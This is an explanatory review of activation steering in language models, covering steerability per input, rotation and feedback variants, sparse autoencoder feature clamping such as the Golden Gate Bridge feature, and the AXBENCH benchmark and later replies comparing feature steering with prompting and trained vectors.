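In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at the effect of steering on individual inputs instead of averages. They used the method of Panickssery and colleagues to build vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, and tested them on Llama 2 7B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. For each question, they measured how far the score of the answer showing the behaviour exceeded that of the other answer, at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They fitted a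 straight line through the seven results and called its slope, the change in this difference per unit of strength, the steerability.

The slope varied widely between questions in every set. Some questions had a negative slope, meaning the vector made the behaviour less likely, and in several sets almost half did. An average hides this, because slopes of 3 and −1 average to 1, which looks like modest success.

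The answer format explains part of this. Suppose a vector promotes the behaviour, which adds 1 to the slope, and also the letter B, which adds 2 when B marks the target answer and subtracts 2 when A does. The slope is then 1 + 2 = 3 in the first case and 1 − 2 = −1 in the second. Tan and colleagues had tried to prevent this by making each letter mark the target answer equally often, which should cancel any preference. The models were still easier to steer towards one letter than the other, or towards "Yes" than "No", and the preferred letter varied between behaviours. In many sets, these preferences left most of the variation unexplained.

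The same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models, so difficulty seems to depend mostly on the behaviour or its set of questions. Vectors usually kept working when the team added instructions to the prompt, though less well on average. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the added instructions. This is a problem because steering is often meant to produce behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

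Both models are now old, and multiple-choice letters are an odd way to look for a personality trait, but the results still raise doubts about earlier successes. Panickssery and colleagues write that their vectors consistently steered all seven behaviours they tried. In their results for Llama 2 13B without a system prompt, however, adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) looked for the causes of this unreliability in the activations.

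Bas and Novak tested whether a larger difference between the positive and negative examples predicts how well a vector steers a behaviour. They found no relationship across their 50 behaviours (correlation −0.045, p = 0.756). However, they describe this difference in two ways, once as a difference between activations and once as a difference between the behaviour scores of the example texts, so it is unclear which measure the result applies to.

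The number of examples was a better guide to a vector's quality. For a "vegan" persona, vectors made from more examples could steer more strongly before the text became incoherent. Averaging may explain both findings. Each example contributes the shared difference plus some noise, and the noise in an average of $n$ examples shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Going from 10 examples to 100 cuts it by a factor of about 3.2. Steering multiplies the whole vector, including its noise, by $\alpha$, so a cleaner vector can take a larger $\alpha$. Noise also makes a vector longer, which would make length a poor sign of quality. Consistent with this, Bas and Novak found that as they added examples, the measured difference shrank and steering improved.

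The paper's explanation for the remaining variation is that steering can change a disposition but can't supply knowledge. Steered personality traits scored 90.8, slightly above the 87.9 the same model reached with a prompt. Steered imitations of public figures scored 51.4, far below the 89.1 for prompting. The explanation is sensible, since a vector can hold little biographical detail. However, another part of the paper reports that personas such as pirates and athletes reached higher peak scores than personality traits, which is hard to reconcile with this ranking. The paper also tested steering only at layer 15, and some of the behaviours that scored poorly might have done better at other layers.

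### Rotation in place of addition

Activations grow longer from layer to layer, so a coefficient that works at one layer may do nothing at a later one. To make the strength easier to set, *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) replaces the coefficient with an angle. The method rotates the part of the activation that lies in a chosen plane, which contains the behaviour's direction and one other direction. The rotation leaves the rest of the activation and its total length unchanged.

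Say an activation has the coordinates (3, 4) in this plane, where the first number measures the behaviour. Its length within the plane is 5. Rotating it to 0° gives (5, 0), where the behaviour is strongest. The first number is 2.5 at 60°, 0 at 90° and −5 at 180°. Rotation keeps it between −5 and 5, whereas adding a vector can increase it without limit.

Ablation and addition, the two older edits, are both special cases of rotation if we ignore the activation's length. Ablation rotates the activation to 90° from the direction, while addition rotates it towards the direction without ever reaching it, however large $\alpha$ becomes. An adaptive version of the method rotates only activations that already point towards the behaviour, which addresses the criticism that addition pushes every input in the same way.

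Vu and Nguyen tested models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from three families, mainly on refusal but also on emotion. They report smooth control across the range of angles, with little loss on general benchmarks. Rotation's advantages are therefore mostly convenience and stability, and it still requires a good direction. If a direction partly means "answer B", rotating towards it would cause the same problem as adding it.

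### Feedback between layers

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, borrow a method from engineering instead. If a heater's output is proportional to the gap between the actual and desired temperatures, the room never quite reaches the desired temperature, because the heat supplied falls towards zero as the gap closes while the room keeps losing warmth. Engineers fix this by adding a second term, which responds to the gap accumulated over time. That term can make the heater overshoot, so they add a third, which responds to how fast the gap is changing.

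Nguyen and colleagues treat the layers of a model as the steps in time. At layer $k$, the gap $g_k$ is the difference in means between the examples with the desired behaviour and those without it. In the version they use against toxic language, they measure it after steering the earlier layers. The vector they add is

$$v_k = a\,g_k + b\,(g_0 + g_1 + \dots + g_{k-1}) + c\,(g_k - g_{k-1}),$$

where the constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ set how much each term counts.

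For a one-dimensional example, suppose the gaps at the first three layers are 4, 3 and 2, with $a = 1$, $b = 0.1$ and $c = 0.05$. At the third layer, the vector is 2 + 0.1 × 7 − 0.05 × 1 = 2.65, whereas ordinary steering would add 2. The accumulated gaps add 0.7, and the last term subtracts 0.05 because the gap is shrinking.

They had two models continue 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic language. The table gives the percentage of continuations that a classifier labelled toxic.

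| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17 | 5.80 |
| Vector from one pair of prompts, after Turner and colleagues | 3.96 | 5.57 |
| Average over many pairs, after Panickssery and colleagues | 1.20 | 1.82 |
| Best earlier method, computed layer by layer | 0.68 | 1.21 |
| Feedback | 0.51 | 0.72 |

Using many pairs instead of one gives by far the largest improvement. Feedback improves on the best earlier method by 0.17 points on Gemma and 0.49 on Llama, about as much as a single method's results varied between runs. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 53.1% to 51.3% on Gemma and from 65.3% to 64.5% on Llama.

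The word "feedback" may also overstate what the method does. Nguyen and colleagues calculate the gaps from the training examples and then keep the vectors fixed, so the push doesn't adjust to how toxic a particular answer is becoming.

### What an average leaves out

Both methods still start from a difference in means, which misses any trait that changes the spread of activations but not their average. Suppose that along some direction formal texts have activations of −3 and 3, and informal texts −1 and 1. Both averages are zero, so the vector is zero along that direction, even though the formal texts' activations are always further from zero.

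In June 2026, Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, proposed a way round this. They multiply the activation by a random matrix $A$ that gives it many more entries, and pass each entry through a function $\sigma$ that leaves positive numbers alone and shrinks negative ones. They take the difference in means $d$ in this larger space, add it there, and reverse the steps:

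$$x' = A^{\dagger}\sigma^{-1}\big(\sigma(Ax) + \alpha d\big),$$

where $A^{\dagger}$ maps the result back to the original size. If $\sigma$ multiplies negative numbers by 0.1, the formal activations in the example become −0.3 and 3, with an average of 1.35. The informal ones become −0.1 and 1, with an average of 0.45. The difference is now 0.9 instead of zero, so there is something to add.

The size of the push also depends on the input. With $A = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$, an activation of 1 moves to 1.9, but an activation of −1 moves to −0.1, then to 0.8, and stays at 0.8 when $\sigma$ is reversed, so it moves twice as far. The formula doesn't guarantee that a larger push is right for the inputs that receive one.

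Pham and colleagues report better results than with ordinary mean differences on refusal, truthfulness and multiple-choice behaviour. On refusal, the clearest improvement over a layer-by-layer mean difference was about 6 percentage points, and the improvement was smaller in most of the models. Such a modest rise could come from many inputs moving slightly further in the intended direction or from fewer moving the wrong way. Distinguishing these would require a count by input, like the one Tan and colleagues made.

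## How does steering with sparse autoencoder features work?

A sparse autoencoder learns thousands or millions of directions at once from a model's activations on ordinary text, whereas a difference in means gives one direction for one behaviour.

### The autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with two layers, an encoder and a decoder. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then the medium-sized model of the AI company Anthropic. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a value for each feature:

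$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature is either off or positive. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the features' directions $d_i$, plus a constant:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Training adjusts the weights, directions and constants to minimise this loss, averaged over many activations:

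$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|.$$

The first term measures how badly the autoencoder reconstructs the activation. The second is a penalty on active features, and $\lambda$ sets its size. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could spread every activation over the whole dictionary, and single features would be unlikely to mean anything. The penalty includes the length $\|d_i\|$ because otherwise halving a feature's value and doubling its direction would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. From here on, every direction has length one.

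Suppose activations have two entries, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) for travel, (0, 1) for engineering and (0.6, 0.8) for bridges. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and no constant, the autoencoder could represent the activation (3.1, 3.9) in either of these ways:

| Active features | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel at 3.1, engineering at 3.9 | (3.1, 3.9) | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
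| Bridges at 5 | (3, 4) | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Training favours the single bridge feature, although it reconstructs the activation slightly less well.

This penalty also pushes every value a little too low, because it grows with the size of the values. Newer autoencoders avoid this. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) used a penalty based on the number of active features, regardless of their size, along with a learned threshold below which a feature switches off. Other designs keep only the $k$ largest values.

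Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Larger dictionaries had more "dead" features, which never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, leaving roughly 12 million in use.

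### Clamping a feature

To steer with a feature, a researcher clamps it to a chosen value $c$. If the feature's present value is $f$ and its direction is $d$, the decoder now contributes $cd$ where it would have contributed $fd$, so the activation becomes

$$x' = x + (c - f)\,d.$$

Clamping is activation addition with a strength of $c - f$, which depends on the input. In the example, the bridge feature has a value of 5, so clamping it to 8 adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4). On a recipe, where the feature is off, the same clamp adds 8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.8, 6.4).

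The table compares clamping with ordinary addition for a feature whose highest value on the training text was 5. Each cell gives the multiple of $d$ that the edit adds.

| Edit | Feature at 0 | Feature at 2 | Feature at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add $5d$ | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Clamp to 5 | +5 | +3 | 0 |
| Clamp to 0 | 0 | −2 | −5 |
| Clamp to 50 | +50 | +48 | +45 |

Clamping to 5 leaves an input alone if the feature is already at full strength.

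Clamping a feature to 0 resembles directional ablation, but the two can give different results. The encoder has its own weights, so a feature's value needn't equal the activation's projection on the feature's direction. For example, the activation (3.1, 3.9) has a projection of 3.1 on the travel direction, which directional ablation would remove. Clamping the travel feature to 0 would change nothing, because that feature is already off.

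In the last row, the strength hardly depends on the input any more. This matters because researchers often clamp features far above their normal range. Templeton and colleagues measured $c$ in multiples of a feature's highest value on the training text, and typically tried values between −10 and 10. (The encoder never produces a negative value, but the formula allows one.) They usually had to leave the normal range to get interesting results, which they suspect is because a concept normally activates several related features and they were changing only one. At about 100 times the maximum, the model produced nonsense, such as repeating the same token indefinitely.

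Many researchers add a fixed multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations instead of clamping the feature. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) did this in their main experiments for *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for steering methods, and *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) defines feature steering the same way. The autoencoder then serves only as a source of steering vectors. The steering strength can also change as the model writes. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model* (2025) reports more stable results when the strength decays than when it stays constant.

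### The part the autoencoder misses

No autoencoder reconstructs activations perfectly. What remains is the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, and there are two ways to handle it.

Templeton and colleagues keep it. They split the activation into $\hat{x}$ and $e$, change one feature in $\hat{x}$, and add $e$ back unchanged, which gives the formula above. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, pass on only the edited reconstruction. If the edit is a clamp, the result is

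$$x' = \hat{x} + (c - f)\,d = x + (c - f)\,d - e.$$

In the toy example, $e$ is only (0.1, −0.1), but an autoencoder that explains 65% of the variance misses the other 35%. The discarded part may contain information about the text that later layers need.

Replacing the activation therefore changes the model even without steering. When Lieberum and colleagues inserted unedited reconstructions into Google's Gemma 2 models, the models became worse at predicting text. Reconstructions of the residual stream did the most damage, although they missed about the same share of the variance as those of attention heads and feed-forward layers. Lieberum and colleagues think this is because one layer's output is usually a small part of the stream, while every later layer depends on the stream itself. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in the newer Gemma 3 models.

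An experiment that replaces the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction should use as its baseline the unsteered model with its activations passed through the same autoencoder. Otherwise, some of the damage from poor reconstruction will look like an effect of the feature. Keeping the reconstruction error $e$ avoids this problem but can make a concept harder to suppress, because clamping the feature to 0 leaves in place any part of the concept that lies in $e$.

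### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known example of feature steering uses a feature from the 34-million-feature dictionary that responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature also responded to the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages such as Japanese, Russian and Greek, and to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature to ten times its maximum activation, Claude described itself as the bridge.

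In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to the steered model for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would suggest spending $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

Anthropic called this "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. The edit affected a single direction at one layer, but its effect was less precise, as the model brought up the bridge in reply to most questions, whether or not it was relevant. This is unsurprising, since the clamp applied at every token position and held the feature far above any value it had reached on the training text.

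Two features for computer code are less famous but are better evidence, because their effects are narrow and easy to check. One responds to functions that add numbers. The researchers showed Claude a function that multiplies two numbers and asked what the function returns for 1 and 2. Claude normally answered 2. When the researchers set the addition feature to five times its maximum activation, Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum.

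The other feature responds to errors in code. It was active on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in a set of walking directions. When the feature was set to three times its maximum activation, Claude invented an error message for working code. At −5 times the maximum, Claude predicted that broken code would run and give the right answer. But Templeton and colleagues looked for features with clear meanings, so these cases don't show how well steering works with a typical feature.

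### How features get their labels

The features in a newly trained dictionary are numbered but not named. The bridge feature, for example, is number 31,164,353. To label a feature, researchers usually collect the passages on which it is most active, and then a person or a language model summarises what the passages have in common.

McDougall and colleagues also test the labels. A language model writes an explanation of a feature from passages that activate it and passages that don't. The model then gets this explanation with a shuffled list of passages and predicts which ones activate the feature. Features that are active on many tokens did slightly worse on this test than rarer ones.

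Templeton and colleagues had a larger Claude model rate, from 0 to 3, how well about 1,000 activating passages fitted each of four labels. Passages that strongly activated a feature fitted its label well, but weaker activations were less specific. For example, the bridge feature seemed to respond weakly to other San Francisco landmarks.

A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that by these same ratings, the median passage that activates the bridge feature is unrelated to the bridge, so the label describes only the strongest activations. Templeton and colleagues argue that the strongest activations matter most because they have the most influence on the model's behaviour.

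The objection matters more for clamping a feature to 0 than for clamping it to a high value, where the label holds. Clamping to 0 also changes how the model processes every passage on which the feature was weakly active, and most of those passages may be unrelated to the label.

Researchers can also start from a behaviour and look for features that match it. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report by the developers of the Qwen models, describes the usual procedure. Researchers run the autoencoder on examples with and without the behaviour, average each feature's values over each set, and select the features whose averages differ most. The search for experts that the router favours during a behaviour follows the same logic.

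All of these methods examine only what activates a feature. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature could in principle respond consistently to something yet have no function in the model.

### Input features and output features

Arad and colleagues distinguish input features, which mainly detect patterns in the text, from output features, which mainly affect what the model writes next. They score every feature for both roles.

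Multiplying the feature's direction by the model's decoding matrix, as if the direction were a final residual stream, gives a value for each token. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among the 20 with the highest values.

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly raise the feature. Let $r$ be the rank of the best-placed token from the list among the model's predictions, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. They compute

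$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

with and without steering, and the output score is the difference. If steering turns a very unlikely token into the model's top prediction with a probability of 0.8, the score is about 0.8.

Two features of Gemma 2 show the contrast. The first, at layer 8, favours the token "primary" and is active when the model reads that word. It has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering had no visible effect on a sentence beginning "She saw a", and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". The second feature, at layer 22, favours "hair" and has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

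The "primary" example suggests why a label can mislead. After the word "primary", a model has to predict the next word, which is rarely "primary" again. A direction that encodes the preceding text can therefore lead to quite different words in the output. Training the autoencoder doesn't correct for this, because the loss depends on how accurately the activation is reconstructed and not on how the direction affects later text.

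Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few features scored highly on both.

The team then steered with the features on 50 sentence openings and counted how many of the 20 favoured tokens appeared in each short continuation. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 for all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Keeping a random set of the same size instead made no significant difference. Some of this improvement is expected, since the output score and the test both measure whether steering produces the same tokens. But the result at least shows that a quick measurement on a single prompt predicts the feature's effect on other prompts.

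Features in the middle layers scored low for both roles, which is puzzling because every feature that Templeton and colleagues steered with came from the middle of Claude. The models and dictionaries differ, but the measure may also be part of the reason, because it only detects the tokens that a direction favours immediately. A feature for code errors could influence the text through many later layers, and the model could invent an error message that contains none of the 20 tokens.

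Research also finds that activation is a poor guide to choosing features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features with the highest statistical scores for a behaviour are often not the best ones to steer with. One reason may be that large dictionaries split a concept over several similar features, so picking only the top few misses some useful ones. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) likewise attributes the poor early results of feature steering largely to how researchers selected and labelled the features.

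### What developers have published since 2025

*Qwen-Scope* gives two examples of feature steering in Qwen3 models. In the first, a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the features by their activity on the faulty answer and found one for Chinese text near the top. When they suppressed it, the model answered in English. In the second, they strengthened a feature for classical Chinese, and the model continued a modern story in a classical style. These are single cases, so they don't show how often the method works. The team also used features to train models to switch languages less, which makes the change permanent without steering.

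Google DeepMind (2025) presents the Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders mainly as a tool for studying models. McDougall and colleagues say the release could help solve several open problems, including how feature steering compares with ordinary steering vectors.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, offered feature steering to software engineers. Its *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* argues that editing a model's internals can be much more powerful than prompts and fine-tuning alone. In a February 2026 notice on the same page, the company says it has deprecated its autoencoder demo and API. Companies withdraw products for many reasons, so this is weak evidence about the method.

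### The cost of a dictionary

Each autoencoder covers one place in one model, so full coverage requires hundreds. Lieberum and colleagues trained theirs on the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream of each layer. The table lists the main autoencoders in their release.

| Model | Features per dictionary | Places covered | Training tokens per autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
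| Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) | 16,384 | All three, every layer | 4 billion |
| | 65,536 | All three, every layer | 8 billion |
| | About 1 million | Residual stream, 3 layers | 16 billion |
| Gemma 2 9B (42 layers) | 16,384 | All three, every layer | 4 billion |
| | 131,072 | All three, every layer | 8 billion |
| | About 1 million | Residual stream, 3 layers | 16 billion |
| Gemma 2 27B (46 layers) | 131,072 | Residual stream, 3 layers | 8 billion |

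The release contains more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting versions with different degrees of sparsity. Training them took more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. The team also stored about 20 pebibytes (roughly 20 million gigabytes) of activations, because recomputing them for each training run would have cost more. By comparison, Jalal-Kamali made a working steering vector for a 70-billion-parameter model from 50 prompts.

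Most people who steer with features don't have to train an autoencoder, because they can download one. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Qwen-Scope covers every layer of seven Qwen models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, for which the autoencoders have about 32,000 or 128,000 features. Anyone who wants to steer a different model this way has to train an autoencoder first, but can start from one trained on a related model. McDougall and colleagues made the autoencoders for their chat models by briefly retraining those for the corresponding base models.

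## Do sparse autoencoders steer better than the simpler methods?

On the main benchmark for this question, sparse autoencoder features steered models less well than steering vectors did, and an ordinary prompt beat both. A dictionary of features also takes far more compute to make than a steering vector.

Earlier results looked more promising. In *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, Makelov (2024) found that the best autoencoders were almost as good as dictionaries made from labelled examples for editing a model's answers in the Mary-and-John task. But that task involves little more than two names and their order, and people want to steer models towards far more varied things.

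### AXBENCH

Wu and colleagues built AXBENCH to compare steering methods on hundreds of concepts. They took the concepts from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists autoencoder features with automatically written labels, such as "terms related to apple trees". The tests cover two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, both open models from Google, with 500 concepts per layer. Methods that learn from examples get 144 short texts per concept, half with the concept and half without.

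The steered model then responds to ten everyday instructions that needn't have anything to do with the concept. Five of them serve to choose the steering strength and the other five to score the result. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, gives each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The harmonic mean combines the three:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}},$$

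which counts as 0 if any of the three is 0.

*Steering LLMs?* uses the same scoring and gives two examples. With a feature for China strengthened, Gemma answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, by recommending the Forbidden City. The answer got 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so its overall score was 0. With a feature for alcohol strengthened, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" as "Bonsoir", then advised the reader to drink responsibly. That answer got 2, 2 and 1, so its overall score was 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5.

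The table gives the average scores on Gemma-2-9B. Prompting has two scores because the two layers have different lists of concepts.

| Method | What it does | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks for the concept in words | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations on the prompt | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | Trains a small addition to the weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
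| ReFT-r1 | Trains a single direction | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | Adds the difference between two averages | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Autoencoder feature | Adds the direction of the feature with that label | 0.191 | 0.140 |

A method would average 0.19 if it scored 1.5 on one answer in eight and 0 on the rest. On the smaller model, prompting and LoReFT both scored about 0.7, while sparse autoencoder features scored 0.177 and 0.151. Wu and colleagues, who presented the benchmark at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. Difference in means was among the best methods at detection, and autoencoders were again not competitive.

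AXBENCH found, as its title says, that "even simple baselines" outperform sparse autoencoders. But the simplest way of making a vector also did badly, and at layer 31 it scored barely higher than the features. ReFT-r1 is the more informative comparison because it also steers with a single direction, yet at layer 20 it scored more than three times as high as the features. Using only one direction therefore can't fully explain the features' low scores. The feature's direction seems to be a worse choice than one trained to produce the desired text.

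A feature's label may also be wrong. If a feature makes the model write about France but its automatic label is "travel bookings", AXBENCH tests it on travel bookings and it scores 0. The trained methods avoid this problem because they learn from texts written to fit the label. Anyone who downloads a dictionary and trusts its labels has the same problem, so this is a fair test of feature steering as people would use it, though a less fair test of what the features could do.

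### Choosing features by their effect

Arad and colleagues replied in May 2025 that AXBENCH had used poorly chosen features. They gave each feature an output score, which measures whether raising the feature on one neutral prompt promotes the tokens its direction favours. They then reran the steering test on Gemma-2-9B without the low-scoring features.

| Features kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
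| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The scores in the last row are roughly three times the 0.191 and 0.140 in AXBENCH, and the team concludes that features can compete with supervised methods. At layer 31, the features now beat ReFT-r1. At layer 20, the team reports that they reach 90.7% of the best comparable method's score. That percentage matches a comparison with LoRA's 0.602, but compared with ReFT-r1's 0.630 it would be 87%.

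Much of the improvement came before any filtering. When Arad and colleagues reran the experiment with all features kept, they got a score of 0.387 at layer 31, nearly three times the published figure for what should have been the same experiment. They suggest that the gap arose because they drew different instructions or because the judge is unstable. Filtering raised the average score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31, compared with their own unfiltered scores.

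The filter also changes which concepts are included in the average. Suppose a method scores 1.0 on 20 concepts and 0.1 on another 80, for an average of 0.28. Dropping the 80 raises the average to 1.0, although the method steers no concept any better than before. The scores for LoRA and ReFT-r1 cover all 500 concepts, including those whose features failed the filter, and those methods might also score higher on the remaining concepts alone. The filter is still useful, because it takes only a single forward pass to find out which features will work. But anyone who wants to steer with a discarded concept has to find another feature or use another method.

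### Better training for the competition

In the same month, four members of the AXBENCH team and a new co-author published a better way to train vectors in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025). They used pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. They trained the vector so that adding it made the answer with the concept more likely than the one without, and removing its direction did the reverse. They also varied the vector's strength at random during training, which made training more stable.

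| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| One vector, new training | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, new training | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |

(The two Gemma 3 models had a smaller set of 100 concepts and could write longer answers, so their scores aren't comparable with the rest.)

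Trained methods can beat prompting on the 2-billion-parameter model, but prompting always wins on the larger models, probably because they follow instructions better. Among the trained methods, the single vector did best on both Gemma 3 models. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, it scored 0.892, compared with 0.546 for filtered features.

LoRA's score depends heavily on how it is trained. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 on Gemma-2-2B for a LoRA with a carefully chosen learning rate, while Wu, Yu and colleagues got 0.710 and 0.723 from ordinary LoRA training on the same model. The two adapters also differ in size, but the gap is large enough to make LoRA an unreliable baseline for judging other methods.

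### The rebuttal of May 2026

*Steering LLMs?*, which calls itself a partial rebuttal of AXBENCH, compares sparse autoencoder features with LoRA. It argues that the features perform close to LoRA if they are properly selected and labelled. AXBENCH started from a feature's automatic label, whereas this paper's method starts from text that people have already labelled.

The text comes from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to physics, where users tag their own posts. The researchers run the posts through Gemma-2-9B and treat every feature as a detector for every tag. A baseball feature should be active on posts tagged "baseball" and silent on the others. If $T$ is the share of tagged posts on which the feature is active, and $F$ the share of other posts on which it is active, its score as a detector is

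$$F_1 = \frac{2T}{1 + T + rF},$$

where $r$ is an assumed number of untagged posts for every tagged one. The researchers set $r$ to 999, which makes false alarms very expensive.

Suppose a strict feature is active on 40% of baseball posts and 0.1% of the others, and a loose one is active on 80% and 1%. With $r = 1$, the loose feature scores higher, 0.88 to 0.57. With $r = 999$, the strict one does, 0.33 to 0.14. The researchers prefer strict features because users tend to tag a post's main subject and leave out the minor ones, which makes a feature that is active only on posts full of baseball a safer choice than one that also responds to passing mentions.

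They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs, and dropped features with a low output score. For each remaining pair, they steered the model on 20 instructions at 20 strengths and chose the strength separately for each feature. They say AXBENCH had used one strength for all features.

They tested layers 17 and 32 but tuned the method only on layer 32 and seven of the forums, so the remaining results are a reasonable check against overfitting. The scores appear only in charts. On several forums, features scored about as well as LoRA and far better than in AXBENCH, though prompting still scored higher. When they repeated the test on 100 random features with Neuronpedia labels, the results were about as poor as in AXBENCH, so the improvement probably doesn't come from a more lenient judge.

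The claim about LoRA is weaker than it sounds, because *Steering LLMs?* took LoRA's score (about 0.6) from AXBENCH instead of training a LoRA for the comparison. That score was measured on different layers and, more importantly, on different concepts. "Baseball" is an easier target than many of the labels on Neuronpedia. Prompting scored higher on the new labels, and the paper suggests that the model understood them better because they were simpler. LoRA would probably have improved for the same reason.

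Easier labels don't explain everything, though. Features and prompts received the same labels, and the gap between them mostly closed on the concept score alone. This would be less impressive if the gap closed because prompting was already near the maximum score of 2. The selected features also steered better than random ones under their old Neuronpedia labels. Both results suggest that some features steer well but that the usual labels make them hard to find.

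Leaving out the output score, which had been the whole of Arad and colleagues' method, made only a modest difference. This conflicts with the earlier reply and surprised the researchers, since a feature that detects a topic does not necessarily make the model write about it. Perhaps choosing detectors strictly enough happens to favour features that do both.

The judge also gave some odd scores. When a "cavalry" feature was strengthened, the model tried to clarify the sentence "The chicken is ready to eat" and began by explaining that the horse was ready to eat. The judge gave this response 0 for the concept. In a small trial, Danish students tended to give somewhat higher scores than GPT-4o-mini, but the researchers found no clear sign that the judge favours one method over another.

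The same approach did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the published autoencoders. The positive result therefore depends on one model, one family of autoencoders and topics common enough to have their own tag.

### Does selection give up the main attraction?

Autoencoders are attractive because they find features without labels, but the rebuttal's method needs labelled text. It requires at least 50 posts with the tag, plus the rest of the forum to check for false alarms. AXBENCH gives its supervised methods 72 examples with each concept and 72 without. Somebody with that much labelled text could compute a difference in means, or train a vector that might well steer better.

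*Steering LLMs?* doesn't compare its method with a vector made from the same posts and tags, which would show whether the dictionary adds anything once the labels exist. The method does have one advantage: a single collection of tagged posts can label features for many topics at once. But it can't label features for qualities that people don't tag, such as a slightly condescending tone.

The output score keeps more of the original appeal because it needs no examples of the concept. The tokens a feature promotes come from the model's weights, so a person who wants a story to mention hair more often can search for a feature that promotes "hair" and check its output score. This only works for concepts that a few words can identify.

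In at least one experiment with little labelled data, ablating sparse autoencoder features worked better than the alternatives. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) cites this experiment, in which Karvonen and colleagues tried to stop a model from writing regular expressions (a compact notation for searching text). In the paper's own experiments, on detecting concepts in activations, features sometimes won on a single dataset, but the paper found no way of combining them with simple methods that consistently improved on the simple methods alone.

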